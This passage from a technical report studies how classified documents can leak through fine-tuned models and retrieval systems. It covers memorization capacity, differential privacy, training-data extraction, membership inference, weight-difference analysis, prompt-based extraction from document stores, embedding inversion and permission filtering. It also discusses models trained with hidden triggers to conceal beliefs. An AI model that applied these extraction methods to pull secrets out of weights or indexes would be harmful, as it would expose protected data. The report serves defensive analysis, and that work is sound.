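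The limits add up over repeated disclosures. Twenty separate choices among eight models could convey 60 bits. A score on a test of 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits, so publishing scores for all eight models could convey about 80 bits. Written feedback has no useful limit, because a single bug report such as "the model answered 431, but the right figure is 412" discloses the whole secret.

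Feedback can also affect weights outside the network. If the developer trains its next model on the agency's bug reports, that model depends on the classified documents, even though nobody took the documents out of the network. The original weights are still unchanged, so a hash check on them would pass.

Governments sometimes open such a channel on purpose. According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. NNSA then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones, written at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic used the list to build an automatic filter, which it announced in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear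 chats* (2025). The company ran hundreds of invented prompts through the filter, NNSA checked the labels, and they repeated the process. If NNSA had confirmed or corrected 300 labels one by one, a single round could have conveyed up to 300 bits. The safeguard was NNSA's control over what it shared, since the number of bits doesn't show whether the information is harmless or secret.

An agency can reduce the information a developer receives by limiting the number of different reports it might send. One method that Dwork and colleagues propose uses the fact that a list of mostly expected results has a short description. For example, a list of 100 pass-or-fail results can convey up to 100 bits. If the developer expects passes and the agency reports no more than two failures, only 5,051 lists are possible, so the list conveys at most about 12 bits.

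### How much a weight file can hold

Fine-tuning can put far more than a few hundred bits into a file. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store by training it on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 704 bits (11 per token). Random sequences have no grammar or shared facts, so a model can predict one better than chance only by storing something about it. They calculated how many bits the trained model's predictions would save when compressing each sequence. With more training sequences, the total saving rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

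This figure gives a rough capacity for an adapter. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights, has 32 layers. In each layer, the query matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the value matrix has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns. A LoRA adapter of rank 16, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, adds 16 weights for each row and each column of a matrix it modifies. For these two matrices, that is 212,992 weights per layer, or about 6.8 million in total. At 3.6 bits per weight, the adapter could hold about 3 megabytes and the full model about 3.6 gigabytes.

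The 1,000 reports in the example take up 12 megabytes as plain text. If good compression reduces English to about one bit per character, they would take up 1.5 megabytes, and the adapter would have room for two copies.

The estimate goes beyond the evidence, however. Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models from scratch, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, so Llama is about 400 times larger than their largest model. Llama's weights also already contain what it learned in its original training. Other measurements vary considerably. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

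Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, directly measured how much adapters store. On a base model with 2.2 million weights, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained weight. The lowest figure was for adapters that modify only the attention matrices, which include the query and value matrices. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights, an attention-only adapter stored 0.53 bits per weight.

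| Experiment | Bits per weight | Implied capacity of the 6.8-million-weight adapter | Compared with 1.5 MB of compressed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models trained from scratch on random tokens | 3.6 | 3.1 MB | About twice as much |
| Attention-only adapter, 2.2-million-weight base | 2.03 | 1.7 MB | Slightly more |
| Models trained on random labels | 0.8 | 0.7 MB | Less than half |
| Attention-only adapter, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.53 | 0.45 MB | Less than a third |

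The measured figures are closer to lower bounds than to upper limits, because a better training method might store more. Tan and colleagues trained the Qwen adapters for a relatively short time and found that the attention-only ones were sensitive to training settings.

Even at the smallest estimate, 0.45 megabytes, an adapter could hold about 360,000 whole-number temperatures below 1,024 kelvin, which take 10 bits each. The capacity figures therefore can't rule out secrets in an adapter of ordinary size, although they show that it might not hold every report in full.

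Developers rarely train an adapter just to fill it, so Tan and colleagues also planted random secrets among the training examples for a simple question-answering task. An eight-digit number carries 26.4 bits. After three passes through the data, the adapter had stored an average of 4.5 bits of each number that appeared once in the training set, 18.9 bits of each that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of each that appeared 16 times. At 18.9 bits, the model gives the right number a probability of roughly 1 in 180, compared with 1 in 90 million for a blind guess.

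The results were very different when the experiment was repeated with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and software rewards the correct ones. The adapter stored none of the planted secrets, because the model rarely or never guessed them and so got little or no reward. The adapter did store some information about training examples in an arithmetic task, where the model often produced the right answer unaided. Reinforcement learning on classified tasks may therefore put fewer unguessable facts into the weights, but the weights still depend on the documents.

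### Differential privacy as a middle way

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. A training method A has this guarantee at level ε if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible weight files,

$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in S]$$

Practical versions also allow a tiny extra probability, δ. When ε is small, the training would have produced nearly the same range of weight files without the record. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard technique, DP-SGD. At each training step, the software shortens any record's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds random noise to the sum of the gradients, and then updates the weights.

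The guarantee covers everything the model later outputs, so it conflicts with the purpose of fine-tuning. In the earlier example, training raised the probability of "412" from 0.0001 to 0.6, a 6,000-fold increase. If report 212 is the only source of the temperature, a method that allows this increase must have an ε of at least 8.7, the natural logarithm of 6,000. With ε at 2, the probability could rise at most 7.4-fold, to 0.00074. Differential privacy would protect the temperature by preventing the model from learning it, so the engineer would still need retrieval to get an answer.

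The protection weakens when a fact is repeated across reports. When two training sets differ in k records, the exponent in the bound becomes kε, so a fact that appears in 50 reports has an exponent 50 times as large. Even with a seemingly very strict ε of 0.175 per report, the exponent is then 8.75, which allows the 6,000-fold increase. A model could satisfy the guarantee for every report and still give the right temperature most of the time. With ε at 2, the exponent is 100, and the bound rules out nothing of practical interest.

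VaultGemma, a Google model with a billion weights, shows the same limits in practice. Google trained it from scratch with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The announcement, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), explains that the model's answers essentially do not reflect a fact that appears in only one sequence, but that the model can generally provide a fact that appears in many. The technical report, also titled *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), adds that repeated sequences count as separate records and that the training mixture could include a document up to seven times. For a passage that appears in seven sequences, the factor in the bound grows from 7.4 to about 1.2 million.

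Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and detected no case where it reproduced the next 50. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, ran a similar test on passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B, a larger Google model trained without differential privacy. The researchers had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not count how often each passage appeared in it. Their result is compatible with Google's guarantee, which was not meant to cover repeated text.

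The protection also reduces what the model can do. VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.2, while a Google model of the same size without the guarantee scored 39.8.

An agency could ask for a guarantee that covers a whole compartment instead of a single report. Tiwari and colleagues object that this multiplies ε by the number of records in the group and reduces accuracy proportionally. Differential privacy also treats all users alike, so people with access to Orchard would learn no more about it from the model than anyone else.

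Ganesh and colleagues propose protecting each secret instead of each record. Their method needs a list of the secrets and the training examples that contain each one. It then limits how often training uses those examples, based on how sensitive each secret is. In their experiments, this required only about one-eighth as much noise. They say that identifying the secrets and those examples is perhaps the hardest part of using the method. Agencies have already done some of this work, because classification guides list many secret facts and some reports have a marking on every paragraph. But a paragraph marked Secret may not show which fact made it secret, and two unmarked paragraphs can reveal a secret when combined.

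## Experiments on recovering training data from weights

An adapter can have enough capacity to store a secret without anyone being able to extract it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction. A text is memorized when training has encoded it in the weights, so that the model gives it very high probability, and extracted when somebody gets the model to reproduce it.

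In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted passages of training text, word for word, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. By 2023 they were testing models by giving them the opening of a training text and checking whether the output matched the rest exactly. Models reproduced the text more often when they were larger, when the text appeared many times in the training data and when the opening was longer. These experiments tested memorization from the original training of general models on enormous collections of text. Fine-tuning uses far less text and often goes through it several times, which makes memorization more likely.

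### Word-for-word recitation

In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on hospital records, which resemble a secret archive more than most test data do. They mixed records from a research collection on 296 patients into medical questions and answers, and copied 30 percent of the records ten times. They then gave the model the first 10 to 500 tokens of a passage and counted how often it produced the next 50 exactly or almost exactly. For Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model with about 3 billion weights, the result depended heavily on the adapter's rank, which sets its size.

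| Adapter rank | Exact, record not copied | Exact, record copied ten times | Almost exact, record copied ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21% | 38% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49% | 58% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 50% | 62% |

Records without extra copies were much safer, but the largest adapter still reproduced about 4 percent of them almost exactly. That rate would be too high for an agency that has to show a file reveals nothing classified. Reports in an archive also quote and summarize one another, so some facts will appear many times even if nobody copies a whole document.

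In all these experiments, models trained with adapters reproduced less of their training data than fully fine-tuned models, by a factor of up to ten, and did about as well on medical exam questions. Bossy and colleagues recommend adapters as a way to improve privacy with little loss of performance, though not as a complete solution. But the exam questions did not depend on the patients' records, so a model could answer them without retaining the records. For an agency that wants the model to retain its reports, a very small adapter has the same drawback as differential privacy.

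Agencies that cannot pool their documents might consider federated learning, in which each participant trains on its own data and shares only weights. Bossy and colleagues tested this with three participants. The combined models generally reproduced less training data than models trained on pooled data, but they still reproduced some records, and more after each round of training. Larger models usually reproduced more, but after federated full fine-tuning, a model with 1 billion weights reproduced more than one with 3 billion.

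Some models can also fill in gaps anywhere in a text, so a tester can supply words from either side of a missing passage. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested one such model, LLaDA-8B, before and after full fine-tuning on emails from the energy company Enron. The precision of extraction, normally the share of an attacker's results that are correct, rose from near zero to between 18 and 35 percent after five passes through the emails, depending on the form of the test.

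An outsider would seldom have the opening of a secret report but might know its subject. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that prompting a model with a topic usually worked better for extracting training data than prompting it with opening words. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on AceReason, the near-verbatim extraction rate was 1.19 percent with only topics. The rate with opening words was 0.37 percent, even when an attacker had tampered with the training data to make extraction easier. These rates are low, but the topics did not have to appear in the training data, so keeping report titles secret would not prevent this kind of extraction.

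### Why tests of adapters disagree

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about adapters. They trained versions of GPT-2 for ten passes on scientific papers published after its release. Each model then generated 1,000 texts, and plagiarism software compared these with the training papers. When the training set contained 20 copies of every paper, so that each model was trained on every paper 200 times, more than half the texts from the smallest fully fine-tuned model paraphrased a training paper. Models with adapters had plagiarism rates close to zero regardless of the number of copies.

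Several differences could explain why Bossy and colleagues recovered more. Their tester had the opening of a real record, while Wang and Li gave the model no opening text. Bossy and colleagues also suspect that models as small as GPT-2 memorize little through adapters. The adapters' position may matter too. Wang and Li describe adapters that modify only the attention layers, while those in the table above modified every layer. Attention-only adapters stored the least in the capacity experiments described earlier. Wang and Li acknowledge that stronger extraction methods might recover more.

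A failed extraction attempt does not prove that the weights lack the information. Tan and colleagues point out that their measurements show how much an adapter stores, not how much a particular attacker can extract. For eight-digit numbers that appeared once in their training set, the adapter lacked an average of 21.9 of the 26.4 bits needed to specify each one, so the model gives such a number a probability of about 1 in 4 million. A classifier who asked for it 10,000 times would have a 0.3 percent chance of seeing it.

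The adapter would still help an adversary who already had a short list of candidates, because the model gives the right number about 22 times the probability it would have by chance. If the list had eight numbers and the model gave the other seven only chance-level probability, the right number would get about three times as much probability as the other seven combined. An adversary who could only ask questions and read the answers would miss this, but one with the weights could calculate each candidate's probability directly.

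### Facts in new words

A test for recited passages misses secrets restated in new words, which the classification rules also cover. Wang and Li's software also looks for paraphrases and for condensed or expanded versions of the same ideas. This is closer to the legal standard, but it measures how similar two texts are, not whether they state the same fact. For example, "The Alder valve jams at 431 kelvin" closely paraphrases report 212 but gives the wrong temperature. The table entry "Alder, 139 °C" gives the right temperature but might not register as a copy.

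Short facts can also be easier to store than passages. In the hospital experiment, an adapter of rank 4 recited none of the copied passages exactly. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter of the same rank on a smaller model, with random two-digit codes planted in the training data. For codes that appeared four times, the adapter stored an average of 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in each code, which gives the right code a probability of about 0.44, compared with 0.01 for a blind guess. The two experiments used different models and data, so the comparison is loose. But a temperature is more like a two-digit code than a 50-token passage, so an adapter that recites no passages exactly may still give the temperature when asked.

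Training can even produce a statement that no training document contains. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) had an AI model write a headline about an invented event, such as a dragon boat race at a summer festival in Vancouver, and then 100 news stories based on it. They told the model to spread the headline's content across each story and never state it in one sentence. They trained an adapter on the stories, then added a second adapter that they had trained on 8,760 similar cases to report the hidden headline.

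In 100 new cases, the second adapter recovered the headlines better than direct questions or a summary of a story written by the fine-tuned model. This resembles the problem of association in part 1045, where separate facts combine into a secret. It was an easy case, however, because all 100 stories described one event. A thousand reports on many subjects would be harder to summarize. An adapter trained to report headlines was also essentially useless for the researchers' other task.

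### Whether a particular document was in the training set

In a membership inference test, the tester already has a document and tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. The answer can be sensitive even when the document is not. If a foreign ministry learned that its memo was in an agency's training set, it would know the agency had obtained the memo and could start looking for the leak.

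Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, developed a test that compares the probabilities a fine-tuned model and its base model give to tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Suppose that after "The Alder valve sticks at" the fine-tuned model's first choice is "high", but the probability of "412" has risen from 0.0001 in the base model to 0.01. The fine-tuned model would usually give a wrong answer, yet the rise suggests that it trained on the sentence. The test adds up the rises and falls across the document. Wrongly predicted tokens are the most informative because training adjusts the model most strongly on tokens with low probability, as in the toy model described earlier.

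They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 passages from news articles and tested them on those passages and 10,000 others. The tester needed the probability of each token under both models. The table gives the share of training passages that the test identified when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | Adapter of rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 82.6% | 1.5% |
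| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Adapters gave much better protection, but the advantage shrank as the models grew. More passes over the data also made training passages easier to identify. In a smaller experiment with a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the test identified 54 percent of them after one pass and 90 percent after three.

These rates are most useful to someone with a short list of candidates. An adversary might have 100,000 documents, 600 of which were in the training set. At the rates for the fully fine-tuned Llama-2, the test would flag 594 of the 600 and wrongly flag 994 others. A stricter threshold, which wrongly flags 0.1 percent of documents outside the training set, would find 589 and wrongly flag 99. For the adapter, the stricter threshold would find 26 and wrongly flag 99, so most flagged documents would be false alarms.

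The type of text also makes a large difference. With the same adapter settings, the test identified 46.7 percent of the training passages for a Llama-2 fine-tuned on short news items and 9.4 percent for one fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. Llama-2 may already have learned much of Wikipedia in its original training, leaving less for fine-tuning to change. An agency's classified reports were probably not in a base model's original training data, so experiments on public text could understate the risk. They could also overstate it if the reports are more varied than the public text or appear less often in training.

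A low detection rate may also mean only that the test is weak. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that nine earlier tests on a Llama model with 3 billion weights each identified less than 5 percent of the training examples in a healthcare dataset, at the same false-alarm rate. On the short news items, the test by Ilić and colleagues identified 46.7 percent of the training examples, while the best earlier test they tried identified 15.8 percent on the same model with the same training. An agency could therefore release an adapter that passed the older test but would have failed the better one.

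### How a public base model helps an attacker

A fine-tuned model's behavior reflects both its original training and the new documents. An attacker who also has the base model, which is often public, can isolate the effect of fine-tuning by subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, or by giving both models the same text and comparing their outputs. An adapter makes this even easier because it stores only the weight changes from fine-tuning.

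*JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) measured how much this comparison with the base model improves a membership test on two fine-tuned diffusion models. The test's score is the probability that it ranks a random training passage above a random passage from outside the training data, so guessing scores 0.5. The test scored 0.90 and 0.94 on the two models with the comparison, and 0.61 and 0.64 when it used only the fine-tuned model.

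In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the difference between a model's base and fine-tuned weights to look for the fine-tuning data. The method searches a large public collection for documents that would move the base model's weights toward the fine-tuned ones if used for training. It needs both sets of weights and some knowledge of how the training worked, but none of the training documents.

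One experiment targeted a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to sort news articles into four categories. The method chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages from a pool of 10,000, and the fine-tuned model labeled them. A new model trained on the chosen passages sorted news with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent for random passages and 88 percent for the real training data. The results were weaker on harder tasks. With 14 categories, accuracy was 60 percent for chosen passages, 40 percent for random ones and 88 percent for the real data.

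Morris and colleagues did not recover the original text. The passages they selected were useful substitutes, but only slightly more similar to the real documents than random passages. An adversary who applied the method to an Orchard adapter might find public papers on valves and metallurgy, and so guess the subject but not the temperature. The risk is greater if some training documents have already leaked. When Morris and colleagues added real training documents to the pool, the selection came closer to the true dataset as the share of real documents grew. Random selection from such a pool would also improve, but they conclude that an adversary may be able to pick out real training data this way.

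### Traces of the subject

The subject of a training set can itself be secret, for example if it shows that an agency is studying a particular weapon. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the subject is often easy to identify, even from unrelated text.

They gave a base model and its fine-tuned version 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the activations, the lists of numbers that a layer computes for each token. They then averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens and interpreted it with two existing techniques. One finds the words closest to the difference, and the other adds an amplified copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes. When the training documents were about baking cakes, the words included "culinary" and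 the model inserted cake recipes into unrelated answers.

The researchers tried this on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. They gave the activation results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. The agent identified the general subject or purpose of the training for 91 percent of the models. An agent that had only the activation results did so for 82 percent, and one that had only prompts, up to 50 of them, did so for 39 percent. Details were harder to recover. The first agent gave a largely complete description for 30 percent of the models, and the prompt-only agent did so for 1 percent.

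These were narrow models, each trained on a single theme. Ordinary conversational training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces, and training for a broader specialty fell in between. An adapter trained only on Orchard would probably resemble the narrow models more than an adapter trained on every report an agency holds would. Splitting training by compartment, which makes need-to-know easier to enforce, could therefore make each adapter's subject easier to identify from its weights.

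### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

An output filter can block a fine-tuned model's answers, but it leaves the weight file unchanged. Removing a report from the documents before training keeps that report out of the weights, although other reports may repeat its contents.

Refusal training, in which a model learns to decline certain requests, changes the weights. But it rewards the model for withholding an answer, which a model can do without losing the information. The closest evidence comes from models that researchers trained to hide something.

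*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) examined a Llama model with 70 billion weights that other researchers had taught 52 false beliefs about the automated scoring systems used in AI training, and then trained to conceal them. Kocher and colleagues gave the model and its base version ordinary web text and listed the tokens whose scores had risen most. The list pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, it included "chocolate", and one of the beliefs was that scoring systems rate recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense. The method needs only the two models' output scores, so it would work even if the operator kept the weights private, as long as users could see those scores. However, it produces single words, and an investigator would still have to work out the belief behind each one.

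Goel and colleagues tested another form of concealment, in which each model showed an interest in a secret topic only when a message began with the right code, and otherwise behaved like a normal assistant. When asked without the code what they had trained on, the models gave guesses that scored an average of 1.2 out of 5 for accuracy, and asking 20 general questions raised this only to 1.4. An adapter trained on 4,660 similar models to report the topic scored 4.8, and did almost as well when the researchers replaced the codes with an invisible character it had never encountered as a trigger. A classifier who only questioned such a model would probably have found nothing.

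Diluting the training data can also hide its subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed the documents with an equal amount of ordinary web text, their agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Two of the three models still learned most of the false facts in the documents, while the third learned noticeably less. Kocher and colleagues then found relevant words even in models trained on twice as much web text as subject matter, so dilution had stopped one detection method from working reliably but had not removed the traces.

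None of these experiments trained a model to refuse questions about real secrets, and some kinds of refusal training might remove more of the underlying information than others. An operator who needs to be sure that a report has left no trace in the weights can delete the adapter, go back to the unchanged base model and train again without that report or anything derived from it.

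## Experiments on leakage from document stores and search indexes

Retrieval keeps report 212 out of the weights but leaves it in the document store and the index. Someone who wants the Alder valve's temperature can try to get it by prompting the model, stealing the index or finding a gap in the permission checks. Researchers have studied the first two methods in some detail and the third much less.

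### Drawing documents out with questions

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, ran an early test on two document stores, one with 500,000 Enron emails and one with 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients. The attacker could only type questions, each combining text to steer the search with an instruction to repeat whatever was in the model's context. When the steering text came from random web pages, 116 of 250 questions made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 copy at least 20 tokens directly from the emails, and 115 of 250 did so for the medical conversations. When the steering text was about a particular disease, 183 of 250 questions produced copied medical text.

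More capable models don't solve this problem. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* that GPT-4o reproduced more of the retrieved text than smaller open models when told to repeat it. They attribute this to GPT-4o's better instruction following.

They also tested four defenses: rejecting suspicious questions, ignoring passages that match a question poorly, telling the model not to reveal private text, and telling it to summarize. Each helped against some attacks. Rejecting suspicious questions stopped most attacks, but not one that used ordinary-looking questions and collected paraphrased answers. A strict enough matching rule stopped nearly everything, but it also made the search miss passages that legitimate users needed. Zeng and colleagues had found that summarizing roughly halved leakage from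 random questions but did little against questions aimed at specific information.

In *Privacy-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) test another defense, which adds random noise to the scores for each possible next token as the model writes. This makes the model less likely to copy a passage word for word. With one model, it cut verbatim leaks from 264 to 127 on medical conversations, but only from 120 to 115 on Enron emails. The strictest settings they tried on another model stopped all leakage but made the output unusable.

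The method adds the least noise where the model is most confident, to keep the answers readable. A model copying the temperature "412" from a passage in its context is probably very confident, so the number could appear unchanged in the answer. More noise would protect it, but would also give the wrong figure to an engineer who is entitled to the right one.

All these defenses depend on a model withholding text it has already received, and they take no account of who is asking, which is a weakness for classified work. An engineer with access to Orchard can get the system to recite report 212 without seeing anything forbidden, but a Quarry analyst who does the same causes a breach. The mistake behind that breach came earlier, when the software put an Orchard passage into the analyst's context. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, the system searched the whole store for every question,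 so the results show what happens without a permission filter and are a strong argument for having one.

A filter doesn't prevent bulk copying by someone with legitimate access. An insider entitled to all 600 Orchard reports could use the system to collect their contents much faster than by opening them one at a time. An agency can limit the number of questions and watch for unusual patterns, as it might with downloads from an ordinary archive.

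### Secrets already in the weights

Retrieval also affects what a model reveals from its training data. This matters if an agency adds retrieval to a fine-tuned model, or if a commercial model has already learned a leaked secret from the internet.

Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a small model trained partly on the Enron emails. Without retrieval, 5,000 prompts extracted 245 email addresses from its training data. When they connected the model to a store of Wikipedia articles, the number fell to 2. They also gave the model the openings of 1,000 training emails, and it closely reproduced the continuations of 213 without retrieval and 70 with Wikipedia.

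The result was different when the store contained other people's emails. Without retrieval, the model revealed 306 email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses from its training data. With the email store, it revealed 42 from its training data and 151 from the store.

Each of these tests used a single question and answer. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) extended them to ten-turn conversations with three larger models, also trained on the Enron emails. Their store held Wikipedia passages, and they had checked that it contained none of the target contact details. They counted a detail as leaked only if it did not appear in the model's full input for that turn. Without this rule, 29 to 53 percent of the matches in their main experiment would have been details already in the input, mostly from the attacker's own text.

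The table shows the average number of contact details each model revealed per conversation. "History kept" means the context included all earlier turns, as in most chat systems.

| Model | No retrieval, history cleared | Retrieval, history cleared | No retrieval, history kept | Retrieval, history kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.68 | 0.29 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
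| Pythia-12B | 1.87 | 0.33 | 1.57 | 1.16 |

Retrieval reduced leakage by 74 to 83 percent when the system kept no conversation history, but by only 26 to 38 percent when it kept the full history. Keeping just one earlier turn raised leakage to about the same level as keeping the full history.

Khaderi and colleagues then replaced the retrieved passages with random ones of the same length. When the history was cleared, random passages gave at least 91 percent of the protection that retrieved passages did, so most of the benefit came from having more text in the context, regardless of its subject. An agency shouldn't count this as a safeguard for a fine-tuned model, because the secrets are still in the weights and anyone who obtains them can run the model without retrieval.

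### Rebuilding text from an index

The lists of numbers in an embedding index can take up more space than the text they represent, though the index may look harmless once someone removes the passages. Suppose the software splits the 1,000 reports into 10,000 passages of 200 words and stores 768 four-byte numbers for each. The lists take up about 31 megabytes, compared with 12 for the plain text.

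*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) showed how to turn embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text, back into words. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) describes the method, Vec2Text, step by step. A trained model makes a first guess at the passage, perhaps "The valve fails when hot." The software runs the guess through the embedding model and compares the resulting list with the stolen one. A second trained model uses the difference to correct the guess, and the process repeats until the two lists nearly match.

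*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) reports that 50 rounds of correction recovered 40.6 percent of 32-token passages exactly. The figure rose to 92.0 percent when the software also kept several candidate guesses at each round. Two earlier methods recovered none exactly. A 200-word passage should be harder to rebuild because more text has to fit into a list of the same length. But an adversary doesn't need the whole passage if the rebuilt version has the right temperature.

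Vec2Text needs the embedding model to check its guesses. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares several ways of rebuilding text and finds that all require either access to the embedding model or some leaked examples of text paired with their embeddings. This requirement gives an agency little protection if it uses a commercial or freely available embedding model, since an adversary can get the same one.

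A private embedding model would make the attack harder, but perhaps not by much. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents a method for translating one model's lists into another's without any examples of the same text processed by both. The translated list was closest to the correct text's list 99 percent of the time for one pair of models and 95 percent for another. An adversary could in principle translate a stolen index into a familiar model's format and then rebuild the text, although translation errors would make the result less exact.

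Some proposed protections for the lists are weak. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes a scheme that multiplies every list by a secret number, and points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling each list to length 1. For example, multiplying (3, 4) by a secret 7 gives (21, 28), but both lists become (0.6, 0.8) when rescaled. Random noise is harder to remove, but noise that hides a passage's meaning from an attacker also makes the passage harder to find in a search.

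A thief may not need to rebuild the text, because the index often holds the original passages too. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems and found none that discussed protecting this stored text. An agency should therefore give the index the same protection as the reports. Removing the passages isn't enough to make the index safe to export.

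### Filtering by permission

A permission filter can work before or after the search. Suppose a Quarry analyst asks about the Alder valve, and the system normally retrieves ten passages. If the system searches all 1,000 reports and then removes what the analyst may not read, it might find nine Orchard passages and one Quarry passage, and pass on only the Quarry one. The analyst gets a poor answer, and the shortage of results suggests that another compartment has reports on the valve. If the system filters first, it searches only the 400 Quarry reports and returns the ten best matches.

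The earlier formula for a retrieval system can describe this stricter arrangement. Let D_u stand for the documents that user u may read. The answer is then

$$\text{answer}_u = f(W,\, q,\, R(D_u, q))$$

For the Quarry analyst, D_u excludes report 212, so by the information-flow argument no question can reveal its contents. Training the shared weights W on the report would break this guarantee, because W would then depend on the report.

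Filtering first also prevents users from finding out whether a forbidden document exists. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) cites an attack that infers whether a particular document is in a store from the answers to 30 ordinary questions. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies defenses for retrieval systems against such attacks. With filtering first, a document outside D_u has no effect on the answers, so the attack can't detect whether it is in the store.

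The guarantee holds only if no other part of the system depends on forbidden documents. Many keyword search engines, for example, give more weight to rare words. If the engine counts words across the whole store, adding an Orchard report can change the order of an analyst's Quarry results. Separate indexes for Orchard and Quarry would avoid this, and the eight people with access to both could search the two together. The agency would also have to avoid training the embedding model on the combined reports.

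Permissions can change quickly under this arrangement. If someone leaves the Orchard project, the administrator updates one record and that person's next search excludes all 600 reports. If an agency has trained one adapter on both compartments, it has to end that person's access to the whole adapter or train another.

Permission filtering is important but little studied. Bodea and colleagues scored protective measures from 0 to 1 on relevance, meaning how much attention the papers gave them, and on the maturity of the proposals. Access control for document stores and indexes scored 0.65 for relevance and 0.17 for maturity. They also found much less work on unauthorized insiders than on hiding personal details from users. Ordinary databases have enforced permissions for decades, but the low maturity score for the research papers means there is little experimental evidence on how often these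 filters fail in retrieval systems.

### Filters depend on markings

A filter checks a document's label, not its content. If someone files an Orchard passage under Quarry, the filter will pass it to thirty people, most of whom shouldn't see it. Analysts who need a harmless Quarry report won't find it if someone labels it Orchard. Bodea and colleagues warn that employees with broad editing rights can change labels by accident.

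The US military has acknowledged problems with its own markings. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a memo of October 5 from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg. The memo orders a small trial, within six months, of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, in which designated officials first decide whether information is classified.

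An August public notice about the system described outdated documents, high error rates, frequent overclassification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. A retrieval system that filters by these classification markings inherits their errors. Better markings would make the filter more reliable, and a shared reference could spread one correction to many systems, though it could spread a wrong decision just as easily. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation might reduce human errors but could also misclassify information faster.

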